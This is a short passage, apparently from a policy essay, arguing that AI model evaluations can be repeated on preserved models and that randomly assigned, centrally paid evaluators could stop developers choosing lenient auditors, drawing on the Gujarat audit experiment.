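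AI tests are also easier to repeat than pollution measurements, because a developer can preserve a version of a model for another team to run the same test on, while a factory's smoke disperses. But a preserved model does not include the people who used it or their workplace conditions, so repeating a socio-technical evaluation also requires records of how people used the system.

Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central pool could stop a developer from choosing a lenient one, even if experts disagree about how to define and measure a concept such as emotional dependence. Repeat checks could also show whether an evaluator interviewed the users it described and whether it left out unfavourable results.

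Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors in Illinois, which would make random assignment harder there. AI evaluators also need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where getting to know a client is slow.
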